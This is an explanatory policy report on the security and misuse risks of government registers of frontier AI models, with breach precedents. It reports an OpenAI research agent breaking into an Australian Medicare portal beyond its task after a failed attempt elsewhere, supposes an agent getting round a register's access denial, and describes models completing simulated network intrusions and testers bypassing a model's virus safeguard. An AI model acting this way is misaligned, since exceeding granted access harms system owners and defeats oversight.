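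The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report that gives no source for the figure. The money is for computer systems and staff, but the state had not announced how many people the office would eventually employ. It covers the whole act, including incident reports and risk summaries, so the register alone should cost less. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that the new research centre at Binghamton University has another $55 million in donations and capital.

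Large developers will pay the office's running costs. Section 1428 sets no fixed fee but requires the Department to divide the costs among them "in pro rata shares", without specifying whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If eight developers equally split a bill of $10.4 million a year, each would pay $1.3 million, or 0.26% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register and about 2% of the computing cost of one run of 10^26 operations. If the shares followed revenue, the smallest company would pay much less. A developer cannot save money by staying off the register, because the office can recover the unpaid share on top of the daily fine.

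### What filing costs a company

Filling in New York's form should be cheap by comparison, but working out whether the law applies may be harder. National Law Review advises developers to record in a memorandum how they classified the model, their assumptions about computation, the revenue of affiliated companies, their connections to New York and any exemptions. A privately held company must also trace its larger owners over the past five years.

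The fuller entry that McKernon and colleagues propose would take more work, although they try to limit it to information developers already have. Even several months of a lawyer's and an engineer's time would cost little compared with a $70 million training run, but for a university laboratory that spent $70,000 on a specialised model, that time could cost more than the computing.

Costs also rise if each government designs its own form. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments recognise one another's registrations, so a developer could file once and meet the rules in several places. That would save companies money, but the governments would have to agree on what information to require and trust one another's checks.

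## What could a thief learn from a register, and why does putting it in one place matter?

The cost of filing is small compared with the harm a stolen register could do. A thief would gain little from copying New York's list of developers, but twenty full entries like the one for Heron 2 would reveal trade secrets, security arrangements and methods for misusing the models. The entries would not include the weights, so they would mostly help someone carry out a further theft or attack.

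### Who would want each field

Hostile states and saboteurs would want the locations of data centres. McKernon and colleagues warn of physical attacks, sabotage and espionage, and say that details of a site's chips could help someone steal data from it over a network. They also suggest that governments might record who has access to models that pose serious biological, chemical or nuclear risks, as the United States does for dangerous germs. A foreign intelligence service could use such a record to choose whom to bribe, blackmail or threaten.

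A thief would usually want the model weights. At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, the computing used to train Heron 2 cost about $140 million. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for that.

Descriptions of security measures help an attacker plan. A thief who read Heron 2's entry would learn that two people must approve any copying of the weights, so one stolen password would not be enough. Good security should still work after this kind of disclosure, but an alarm doesn't work if criminals know what level triggers it. A criminal who knew Northfield's daily limit of 50 flagged requests would stop at 50.

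Rival companies and foreign governments would want the architecture and training details, such as Heron 2's new method for long documents. McKernon and colleagues advise great caution with these details because a better design can make a model much more capable. A leak could give powerful techniques to developers who cannot use them safely, or make competitors race harder. Few thieves could use a design directly, because they would need many chips. The information also loses value as rivals make the same discovery.

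Evaluation results are useful to far more people. Anyone with a Northfield account could try to repeat the method testers used to get past Heron 2's block on virus questions. Northfield could at least suspend access while it fixed the fault. McKernon and colleagues point out that nobody can suspend access to a model whose weights are public, so a leaked method for misusing one could stay useful as long as people keep copies of the weights.

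Release dates and incident reports would interest dishonest investors. Suppose Northfield trades on a stock exchange and reports a serious incident to New York on Monday, and the public learns of it on Friday. A thief who read the report on Monday could bet on a fall in the share price without knowing anything about AI. New York's office will hold incident reports as well as register entries, so one break-in might expose both.

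Much of the rest is already public. McKernon and colleagues consider basic company details low-risk because they are public, apart from client lists, detailed finances and personal information. Developers publish user guides and many test scores. Planning applications and satellite photographs reveal many of the largest data centres. Copying such facts into a register adds almost no risk, except that a thief can use an official figure to confirm a guess.

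### How harmless facts combine

Details that reveal little on their own can reveal a lot when combined, an effect known as aggregation. Heron 2's entry gives no location, but it gives the cluster's capacity and the cloud provider's name. If planning documents show that only one of the provider's sites has enough electricity for a cluster of that size, the thief knows which building to target. If a careers website shows that only three Northfield engineers can approve copies of the weights, the thief also knows whom to approach.

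McKernon and colleagues' design leaves out locations but asks for other details that may reveal them. Someone checking each field separately would not notice this weakness.

AI also makes it easier to piece clues together. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw into a closed test environment on its own research platform. Although AISI had taken some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

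A register also lets a thief compare companies, because every developer answers the same questions. The thief could sort twenty entries by strength of security and attack the weakest company first, or find the cloud provider that most of the companies share. Officials need to compare companies too, so it would be difficult to keep that ability from anyone who stole the whole file.

### The arithmetic of one more copy

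The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose each of twenty developers has a 5% chance each year of leaking its own file, and the leaks are independent. The government then creates a register with a copy of every file, and the register also has a 5% chance each year of a breach that exposes them all.

| In one year | No register | With the register |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer's file gets out | 5% | 9.75% |
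| Expected number of files that get out | 1 | 1.95 |
| Chance that at least one file gets out | 64% | 66% |
| Chance that all twenty get out | About 10^-26 | At least 5% |

Without the register, the expected number of leaks is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance that all twenty files leak is 0.05^20, or about 10^-26. With the register, a file stays secret only if both copies do. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so each developer's risk rises from 5% to 9.75%.

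Expected leaks nearly double because each file has a second copy, wherever that copy is kept. If twenty separate offices each held one developer's file, with the same 5% risk, the expected number would also be 1.95, but the chance of losing every file together would still be negligible. Putting all the copies in one place creates the 5% chance of a total loss.

Concentration therefore matters to the extent that losing twenty files at once is worse than losing them one at a time, which it probably is. When one developer has a serious breach, its customers can move to another, and the few available specialists can focus on helping it. After a breach of the register, every developer would need to change its defences in the same week, and customers would have no unaffected developer to move to.

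### Why a pool attracts thieves

Thieves choose their targets, but the calculation treats a breach as an accident with a fixed probability. Suppose each developer holds one file worth 1 unit to a thief, and a break-in costs the thief 5 units. Breaking into a single developer would lose the thief 4 units. If breaking into the register also costs 5, the thief would gain twenty files and make a profit of 15. The attempt would be worthwhile on average if its chance of success were above one in four.

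So a developer whose file was not worth stealing on its own could lose it because the government stored it with nineteen others. To remove the thief's profit, breaking into the register would have to cost more than 20, four times the cost of breaking into one company. This assumes that the thief can use every file. A spy agency probably could, but a rival company might want only the best two or three designs.

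### Where the example exaggerates the risk

Real leaks are not independent, because many developers rent computers from the same few cloud companies and use the same security products. Suppose a supplier that all twenty developers share accounts for 2 of each developer's 5 percentage points of risk. The chance that all twenty lose their files in the same year is then 2% without the register and about 7% with it. That is still a large increase, but the comparison with 10^-26 greatly overstates it.

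A register may be better protected than a small company. If its yearly chance of a breach that exposed every record were 1%, each developer's total yearly risk would be about 6% instead of 9.75%. But governments have lost very sensitive files, so any claim that a register is better protected needs evidence.

Even a very secure register adds some risk, because developers keep their own copies. The register could reduce the total risk only if it led developers to improve their security, for example because officials noticed a weakness in an entry. To keep the total from rising, each developer would have to cut its own risk from 5% to about 4% if the register's risk were 1%, and to zero if it were 5%.

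The example also assumes that the register holds everything in the developer's file. A real entry would omit the weights, the code and most internal documents. If a stolen entry did a tenth as much harm as a stolen company file, the register would add the equivalent of about 0.1 leaked files a year instead of 0.95. Limiting what the register records could therefore reduce the harm from theft more than a fairly large improvement in security would.

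### How AI has changed attackers' costs

Breaking into a network has quickly become easier in 2026. In April, AISI reported on a test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In AISI's testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

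According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

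The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, which is roughly what a thief would need to copy a register. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The models found weaknesses by experiment and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

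A real thief would face obstacles that the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections for passwords, and nobody was watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

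Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" challenges. An office with excellent defences and staff on watch may therefore still keep such a model out.

The safeguards on commercial models will probably protect a register for only a short time. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and in July AISI found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, the first year of New York's register. That could take longer, since in NIST's results for The Last Ones, the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached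 step 28.5.

Defenders can use the same tools. AISI used several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform, which many users share. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. A filing portal with an account for each developer could have a similar flaw. UK government pilots have also used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in official systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

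According to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, a deceptive message, the misuse of a genuine account or an attack on a remote-access service. A register that accepts online filings from developers would be open to most of these, so simple precautions matter too.

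Suppose that, in the example of the pool, AI cuts every attacker's costs by nine-tenths. Breaking into a well-defended register now costs 5 instead of 50, so its twenty files become worth stealing. Breaking into a single company costs 0.5, so each company is worth attacking too. In Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, warns that "Attackers go where defences are weakest". If that is right, thieves may prefer a poorly defended developer to a well-defended register, although only the register would give them all twenty files in one successful attack.

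### When the benefit exceeds the expected loss

As far as theft is concerned, a register is worthwhile if

B > C + p × L.

B is the yearly value of what officials can do with the central copy but could not do by asking developers for the same information. C is the yearly running cost, including developers' time, and p is the yearly chance of a breach. L is the harm a breach would do, not counting harm from information a thief could easily find elsewhere.

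A register of names and contacts needs only a modest benefit to justify it, because the expected loss from a breach is small. Sensitive fields make the register harder to justify, because they increase the harm from a breach and attract more capable thieves. If a breach of a basic register would do $10 million of harm and has a yearly probability of 2%, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Adding every developer's methods for getting past safety measures might raise the harm to $1 billion and the probability to 5%, for an expected loss of $50 million a year.

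The risk of a breach also accumulates. A 5% chance each year becomes about 40% over ten years, so an authority that never deletes old entries should expect some of them to be stolen eventually.

In this example, the methods would have to be worth at least $49.8 million a year to justify adding them, before counting any extra running costs. That is nearly five times the office's first budget, reportedly $10.4 million, but small compared with the cost of the disasters that advocates hope to prevent. If having the methods on file, instead of requesting them when needed, cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be $50 million a year, just enough to cover the added risk.

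## How well have governments protected such data?

Governments have lost most of the kinds of information that a full AI register would hold, including security plans, confidential company filings and files on people with access to secrets. These cases are good evidence of how a register could fail, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is to fail in a given year, which had to be assumed in the risk calculation above.

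### The US register of dangerous chemical sites

An American register of chemical plants is the closest match to a detailed AI register. From 2007, sites that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of federal computer networks, later ran the system.

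A site first reported which chemicals it had, how much of each, and how it stored them. If officials judged the site high-risk, it also had to send an assessment of its weaknesses and a plan covering its fences, locks, alarms and computer security. The assessments could include admissions of poor training or too little money, according to a letter CISA (2024) sent the companies. Companies also submitted the names of employees and visitors so officials could check them against a list of suspected terrorists.

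Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. CISA could no longer require sites to file anything, but it kept the existing files, which went back to June 2007.

Six months later, an intruder got into the system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024. The intruder installed a hidden program for running commands and used it several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered all federal agencies to protect themselves against serious flaws in Ivanti's devices. Its director later told Congress that CISA had rapidly followed its own order. Even so, CISA learned of the intrusion from an outside researcher and a supplier. The same flaws exposed a second CISA system, which holds information about critical infrastructure.

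CISA found no evidence that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or copied any data. It had encrypted the files, and it believes the keys were hidden from the intruder. The US senator Grassley (2025) demanded more answers from CISA in a letter, attaching an earlier notice to Congress dated April 2024. In that notice, the department called the system "antiquated" and admitted that CISA had too little visibility into it to rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence". Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys stored inside the system.

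CISA finished its investigation after that notice and may have settled some of the doubts. But investigators cannot recover activity records that an old system never made, so it is probably impossible to prove that nobody stole the files, though there is no sign that anyone did.

The system held personal data on 506,191 people. Every record had a name and date of birth, but fewer than 1% (about 5,000 people at most) had details such as a passport number. Collecting so little limited the possible harm but made it harder to warn people. CISA had never had permission to collect their addresses, so it asked the companies to pass on the warning voluntarily. It sent that request on 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion. Journalists had already reported the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

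The sites' assessments of their own weaknesses resemble the security and evaluation fields in the Heron 2 entry. Stolen plans for a chemical plant would probably stay useful for longer than that entry, because a plant cannot quickly move its tanks or rebuild its fences, while Northfield could change an alarm level in an afternoon. But CSAT held much less commercially valuable technology than a full AI register would. New York's list of developers is far less sensitive than the contents of CSAT or a full register, though its quarterly risk summaries could be closer to them in sensitivity.

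Lawmakers could also abolish an AI register without ordering officials to delete its entries, which would leave the data at risk with no further benefit.

### The European Commission's three breaches in 2026

The European Commission, which will hold the EU's AI database and model notifications, had three known security breaches in 2026.

The first incident affected the system that manages European Commission staff's mobile phones. It may have exposed some names and phone numbers, and the Commission contained it within nine hours, according to ITPro's *European Commission confirms data breach as ShinyHunters group claims responsibility*.

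The second, in March, was much larger. It affected the service, run on Amazon's cloud, that hosts europa.eu websites. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, traced the break-in to Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through a normal update.

On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a secret key to one of the Commission's Amazon accounts. They searched for more keys and created a new one under an existing user's name to avoid notice. The Commission's security staff received alerts on 24 March and shut the attackers out the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of the service, 42 of them within the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

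CERT-EU confirmed that the data included names, usernames, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of these emails were automatic notices, but some may quote messages from members of the public. CERT-EU was still analysing the websites' databases when it published this account. CERT-EU did not mention the AI database, and there is no public evidence that the attackers took any AI register data. The duty to register high-risk systems has not yet begun, so the AI database probably held little data.

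The Commission detected the third attack on 22 October. It took several applications offline as a precaution. The attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). On 19 November a spokesman said there was no evidence of a breach affecting staff data. Four days later the Commission confirmed that the attack had leaked personal data about users of EU Academy, a training site open to outsiders. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale* quotes an official saying that the data included names and email addresses and that the attack was not over. The Commission suspects a group backed by China, according to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026).

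If the Commission kept the AI database's closed section or the model notifications on a shared platform like the one breached in March, a single stolen key could expose them along with the files of dozens of unrelated bodies.

### Files on people with security clearances

In 2015 the US government's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had copied its background checks on 21.5 million people. Most were applicants for government posts or security clearances, and about 1.8 million were other people named in the files, mainly the applicants' spouses and partners. Applicants for clearances had answered questions about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health.

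The intruders logged in with a contractor's credentials in May 2014 and copied the files that summer. OPM did not notice until April 2015. Its inspector general had warned about weak security for years, and many users could still log in without a second proof of identity.

OPM also lost the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they could a stolen password. Its director resigned, Congress paid for years of identity protection, and in 2022 the government agreed to a $63 million settlement with people who had suffered losses. American officials suspected China. There was little sign of ordinary identity fraud, which fits the theory that a spy agency wanted the files for its own use.

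An AI register would list far fewer people and hold much less about each of them. The resemblance would be closer if governments recorded who has access to the most dangerous models, as McKernon and colleagues suggest. If twenty developers each listed fifty employees with this access, the register would name 1,000 people. A foreign intelligence service could study each of them, which would be much harder with 21.5 million.

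### Company results stolen for the stock market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, runs a filing system called EDGAR. Companies use it to submit financial results and other documents, most of which soon become public. They can also send test filings to check that the system will accept a document. In 2016 some of these contained real results that the companies had not yet announced.

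Hackers got past EDGAR's login controls that year and copied thousands of files. According to the SEC's 2019 complaint, traders made at least $4.1 million by using the information to buy and sell shares before at least 157 earnings announcements. Prosecutors described one case in which a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the hackers copied it six minutes later. A trader then bought about $2.4 million of shares before the company announced its results at 4:02, and made a profit of more than $270,000.

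The SEC fixed the flaw in October 2016 but did not learn of the possible trading until August 2017. It told the public the following month. In January 2019 it sued nine people and companies, and prosecutors charged two Ukrainian men.

The EDGAR theft is the best precedent for the earlier example of a thief who trades on Northfield's incident report. It also shows that officials need to protect information even when it will be public within the hour. If an AI register's portal had a practice mode, developers might upload real entries to it, as companies did with EDGAR's.

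### A publishing mistake in California

California's Department of Justice keeps records of people who apply for permits to carry concealed guns. In June 2022 it launched a public website with charts of gun statistics. Staff believed that visitors could see only the charts, but anyone could download the personal records behind them.

The mistake exposed the records of about 192,000 people, including names, dates of birth, driving licence numbers and, in many cases, home addresses. The data stayed online for about 12 hours, and people at 507 internet addresses downloaded them 2,734 times. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which the state hired to investigate, found that the release was unintentional and blamed poor training, limited expertise and weak oversight. The department offered credit monitoring to the people affected, but it could not recover the downloaded copies.

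The California department published the data itself, so better defences against hackers would not have helped. Registers that mix public and confidential fields, as the EU's and New York's will, are open to the same mistake.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare and health benefits, ran an old website with statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Researchers used the site for totals and trends. It was separate from the systems that hold patients' records.

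In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research task about medical spending to an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare site. The agent found that it could send instructions to the server through the public search page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

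OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The agent did copy unpublished health statistics, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

The delays in reporting the break-in were more worrying than the data involved. The break-in happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff read the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government had not detected the break-in on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports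 that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

After an AI hack, the Australian government told departments to review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI regulator and a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

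The statistics were much less sensitive than Heron 2's entry, but the website worked like a partly public register, with a search page in front of files visitors were not supposed to see. The intruder was also unlike the profit-seeking thief in the earlier example. Suppose a journalist asks an AI agent how much computation went into Heron 2, and the register denies the agent's request for the figure. A badly controlled agent might look for a way around the denial, even though the journalist never asked it to break in and had nothing to gain from the rest of the file.

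### How often do registers lose data?

These cases are all breaches, and registers that stay secure are rarely written about, so this list makes governments look worse at protecting data than they are. To measure the risk properly, a researcher would have to choose a set of sensitive registers in advance and count their breaches over many years. No government appears to publish such a count.

Services Australia had 6,042 privacy incidents in the three years to June 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office. It reported 89 data breaches to the privacy regulator in the final year, up from 50 the year before. The agency handles records on most of Australia's population, and many of the incidents were probably small errors, such as a letter sent to the wrong person. A register covering twenty companies would have far fewer opportunities for that kind of mistake.

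The White House budget office counted 32,211 security incidents at US federal agencies in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 11 were "major", the category that the CSAT intrusion later fell into. The government runs thousands of computer systems, so the average system's chance of a major incident was well below 1% that year. But a register full of security plans and test results would probably attract more determined attackers than the average system, which holds little that a foreign government would want.

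CSAT's own record gives a higher rate of 6% a year, based on one known intrusion in about 16 and a half years. That is probably too high as a general estimate, since CSAT is in the sample only because someone broke into it. The rate also counts an intrusion in which the intruder may have taken nothing.

Some breaches also go unnoticed, so the known numbers are too low. The table compares how long each organisation took to discover its problem and then to tell the public or the affected companies.

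| Case | Time to discovery | Further time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical sites | 3 days | Nearly 5 months |
| European Commission, March 2026 | 5 days | 3 days |
| US clearance files | 11 months | About 3 months |
| SEC filings | About 5 months | 11 months |
| California gun permits | About 12 hours | About a day |
| Services Australia | 12 weeks | 13 days |

An intruder who only copies files may leave nothing for users to notice. Services Australia might never have found out about the agent if OpenAI had not checked its own records. Intruders may therefore have copied data from some registers that have no known breaches.

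Even if a register has never been breached, that is fairly weak evidence of good security. A register with a 5% chance of a breach each year still has a 36% chance of going twenty years without one (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Looking at the kinds of register that McKernon and colleagues chose as models can reduce the selection problem, because they did not choose them for their security failures. These include registers of medicines and nuclear material. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took confidential documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The hackers took only part of the agency's files on medicines, but the stolen documents were commercial submissions to a regulator, much like the technical fields of an AI register.

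The International Atomic Energy Agency has a better record. It has collected confidential declarations about nuclear material from dozens of countries for decades, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the whole collection. But in 2025 the agency reported that Iran had obtained and analysed some of its highly confidential documents. Countries have a strong reason to keep the agency's system secure, because it holds their own nuclear secrets. A state office with a few full-time employees would find it hard to reach the same standard.

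Routine government security is often well below that level. In 2023, only 25% of Australian government bodies rated themselves at level 2 on a scale of 0 to 3 across eight basic protections, according to TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* (2024). A 2024 audit found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep working or recover after a major cyberattack.

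The American average of well below 1% is probably too low for a register with sensitive technical fields, while CSAT's 6% is probably too high. A yearly risk of 1% to 5% seems a reasonable working estimate for a competently run register, but this is a judgement rather than a measured rate, and it is based on years when attackers had weaker tools. Australia's cybersecurity agency issued over 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in its latest reporting year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but the agency also reported that AI was helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. Plans for a register that opens in 2027 should therefore assume a risk at the upper end of the range.

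## How could the authority that holds a register misuse it?

An official who wants to misuse a register does not have to break into it, and some kinds of misuse may even be legal.

Function creep, the use of data for something other than its original purpose, is easy because one agency has already collected the facts and another can get them by sending a letter. Suppose tax inspectors doubt the computing costs that Northfield deducted from its profits. Heron 2's entry lists the cloud provider and the number of operations, so the inspectors could estimate the real cost at about $140 million. Northfield may deserve the inquiry, but it supplied those figures for the oversight of AI.

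A filing duty also lets officials put pressure on a firm. A full entry has so many fields that most developers will make mistakes, and the authority will not have time to pursue them all. An official who wanted a favour from Northfield could pursue the firm for an error and ignore the same error in a rival's entry. Officials could also delay their answer when a firm needs one before it launches, as providers of generative AI services do in China. If Heron 2 would earn $2 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost Northfield $60 million. Officials in New York have less scope to do this because they cannot reject a complete and truthful statement, though they could still dispute whether it is complete.

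An official could favour one firm by telling it another firm's secrets in conversation. For example, an official who hopes for a job at a rival company could explain to it how Northfield's new method for long documents works. A government that depends on one supplier for defence work might pass on the same information to help that supplier. This kind of misuse is the hardest to document because nobody would have to copy a file.

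Officials can also use an entry to find individual people. New York's statement names a private company's larger owners and three contacts, and a fuller register might list the staff who can copy the weights. Police looking for the source of a leak could start with that list, and so could officials who wanted to intimidate a critic. A register of AI agents could also expose their users.

### Census answers in two world wars

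The US census shows how a promise about data can fail. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxation or the army, and that nobody could be harmed by answering it. A 1909 law protected the answers of businesses but not those of individuals. During the First World War, officials used individual answers to investigate and prosecute people who had not registered for the draft, and argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*).

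Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. In 1939 the FBI proposed opening the answers to intelligence agencies, and the census director, William Lane Austin, organised the opposition. The Roosevelt administration forced Austin to retire in 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the plan within days of taking office, and in March 1942 Congress let the Commerce Department give census records to any agency that wanted them for the war.

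In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington to help it investigate reported threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that census officials supplied the information seven days later. Seltzer thought the speed suggested that such requests were already routine.

History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* points out that wartime law made the Census Bureau's disclosures legal. The bureau had also supplied statistics that helped the military move Japanese Americans from the West Coast to inland camps, and in 2000 it apologised for this. The wartime power to disclose individual data lapsed in 1947.

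### Company returns in antitrust cases

A closer precedent for an AI register involves confidential company data. The Federal Reports Act of December 1942 let one agency pass confidential information to another if the second agency could have demanded it under threat of criminal penalties. Government statisticians thought this would save businesses from filling in the same form twice. The Justice Department later argued that its power to seek subpoenas met the condition.

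In 1957 the Justice Department was investigating whether oil companies had fixed prices during the Suez crisis. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Bureau of Mines for its petroleum files, which held statistics that the companies had reported voluntarily. The reporting forms let companies refuse disclosure to anyone except defence agencies. The Interior Department, which ran the bureau, refused at first but gave in that September.

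A grand jury indicted 29 companies in May 1958, and a judge acquitted them in February 1960. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the disputed files played a part in the trial. An official who had opposed the transfer still wanted it kept quiet, writing that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, wanted companies' census forms for its own cases. Edward Goldfield, then a senior census official, later recalled suggesting that the FTC copy the blank form, put its own name on it and send it to the companies. FTC staff replied that companies would answer less honestly. The promise of confidentiality had led companies to answer the census more honestly, which made their forms better evidence against them.

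The Census Bureau would not hand over its forms, so the Federal Trade Commission demanded the copies that companies had kept. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the St. Regis Paper Company had to surrender its copies, because the law protected only those the government held. Congress changed the law the following year to protect the companies' copies too.

There was a serious argument for giving the investigators access to the data. Price-fixing harms the public, and Congressman Emanuel Celler complained that secrecy reduced law enforcement to "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government. But reuse also damages the data. The census director, Richard Scammon, wrote in 1961 that some of the largest companies had stopped supplying data for a few basic statistics. A register of twenty AI developers would quickly become less useful if even two or three answered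 as vaguely as the law allowed.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agreement led several senior IRS officials to leave, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026).

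ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289 (3.7%), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS found about 90% of these by matching names with social security numbers or other taxpayer numbers.

Tax law allows such a disclosure only if the requesting agency supplies the person's name and address, and only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case. For most of the matches, the IRS checked only that ICE's address field contained a number that could be a postcode. Some of the fields read "Unknown Address". The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the results.

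The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled separately on the agreement and on how the IRS carried it out. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement, because the statute lets the IRS share addresses if a request meets its conditions. In September it upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried out the agreement, finding that the IRS had probably broken both conditions. The judges also warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure, as reported in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

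A court in Massachusetts went further in February and barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they already had. The plaintiffs there also sued the Social Security Administration, but the order does not apply to that agency. The government appealed, and a hearing was due on 7 October.

### Do AI developers have reason to worry?

Three events in the United States in 2026 are relevant to how a government might treat a developer that has displeased it, though none relied on a register.

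#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 relied on the same act, so a national register might have rested on a law that officials later threatened to use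 against an AI developer.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two separate laws.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued the military could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions but said that AI was not yet reliable enough for some uses.

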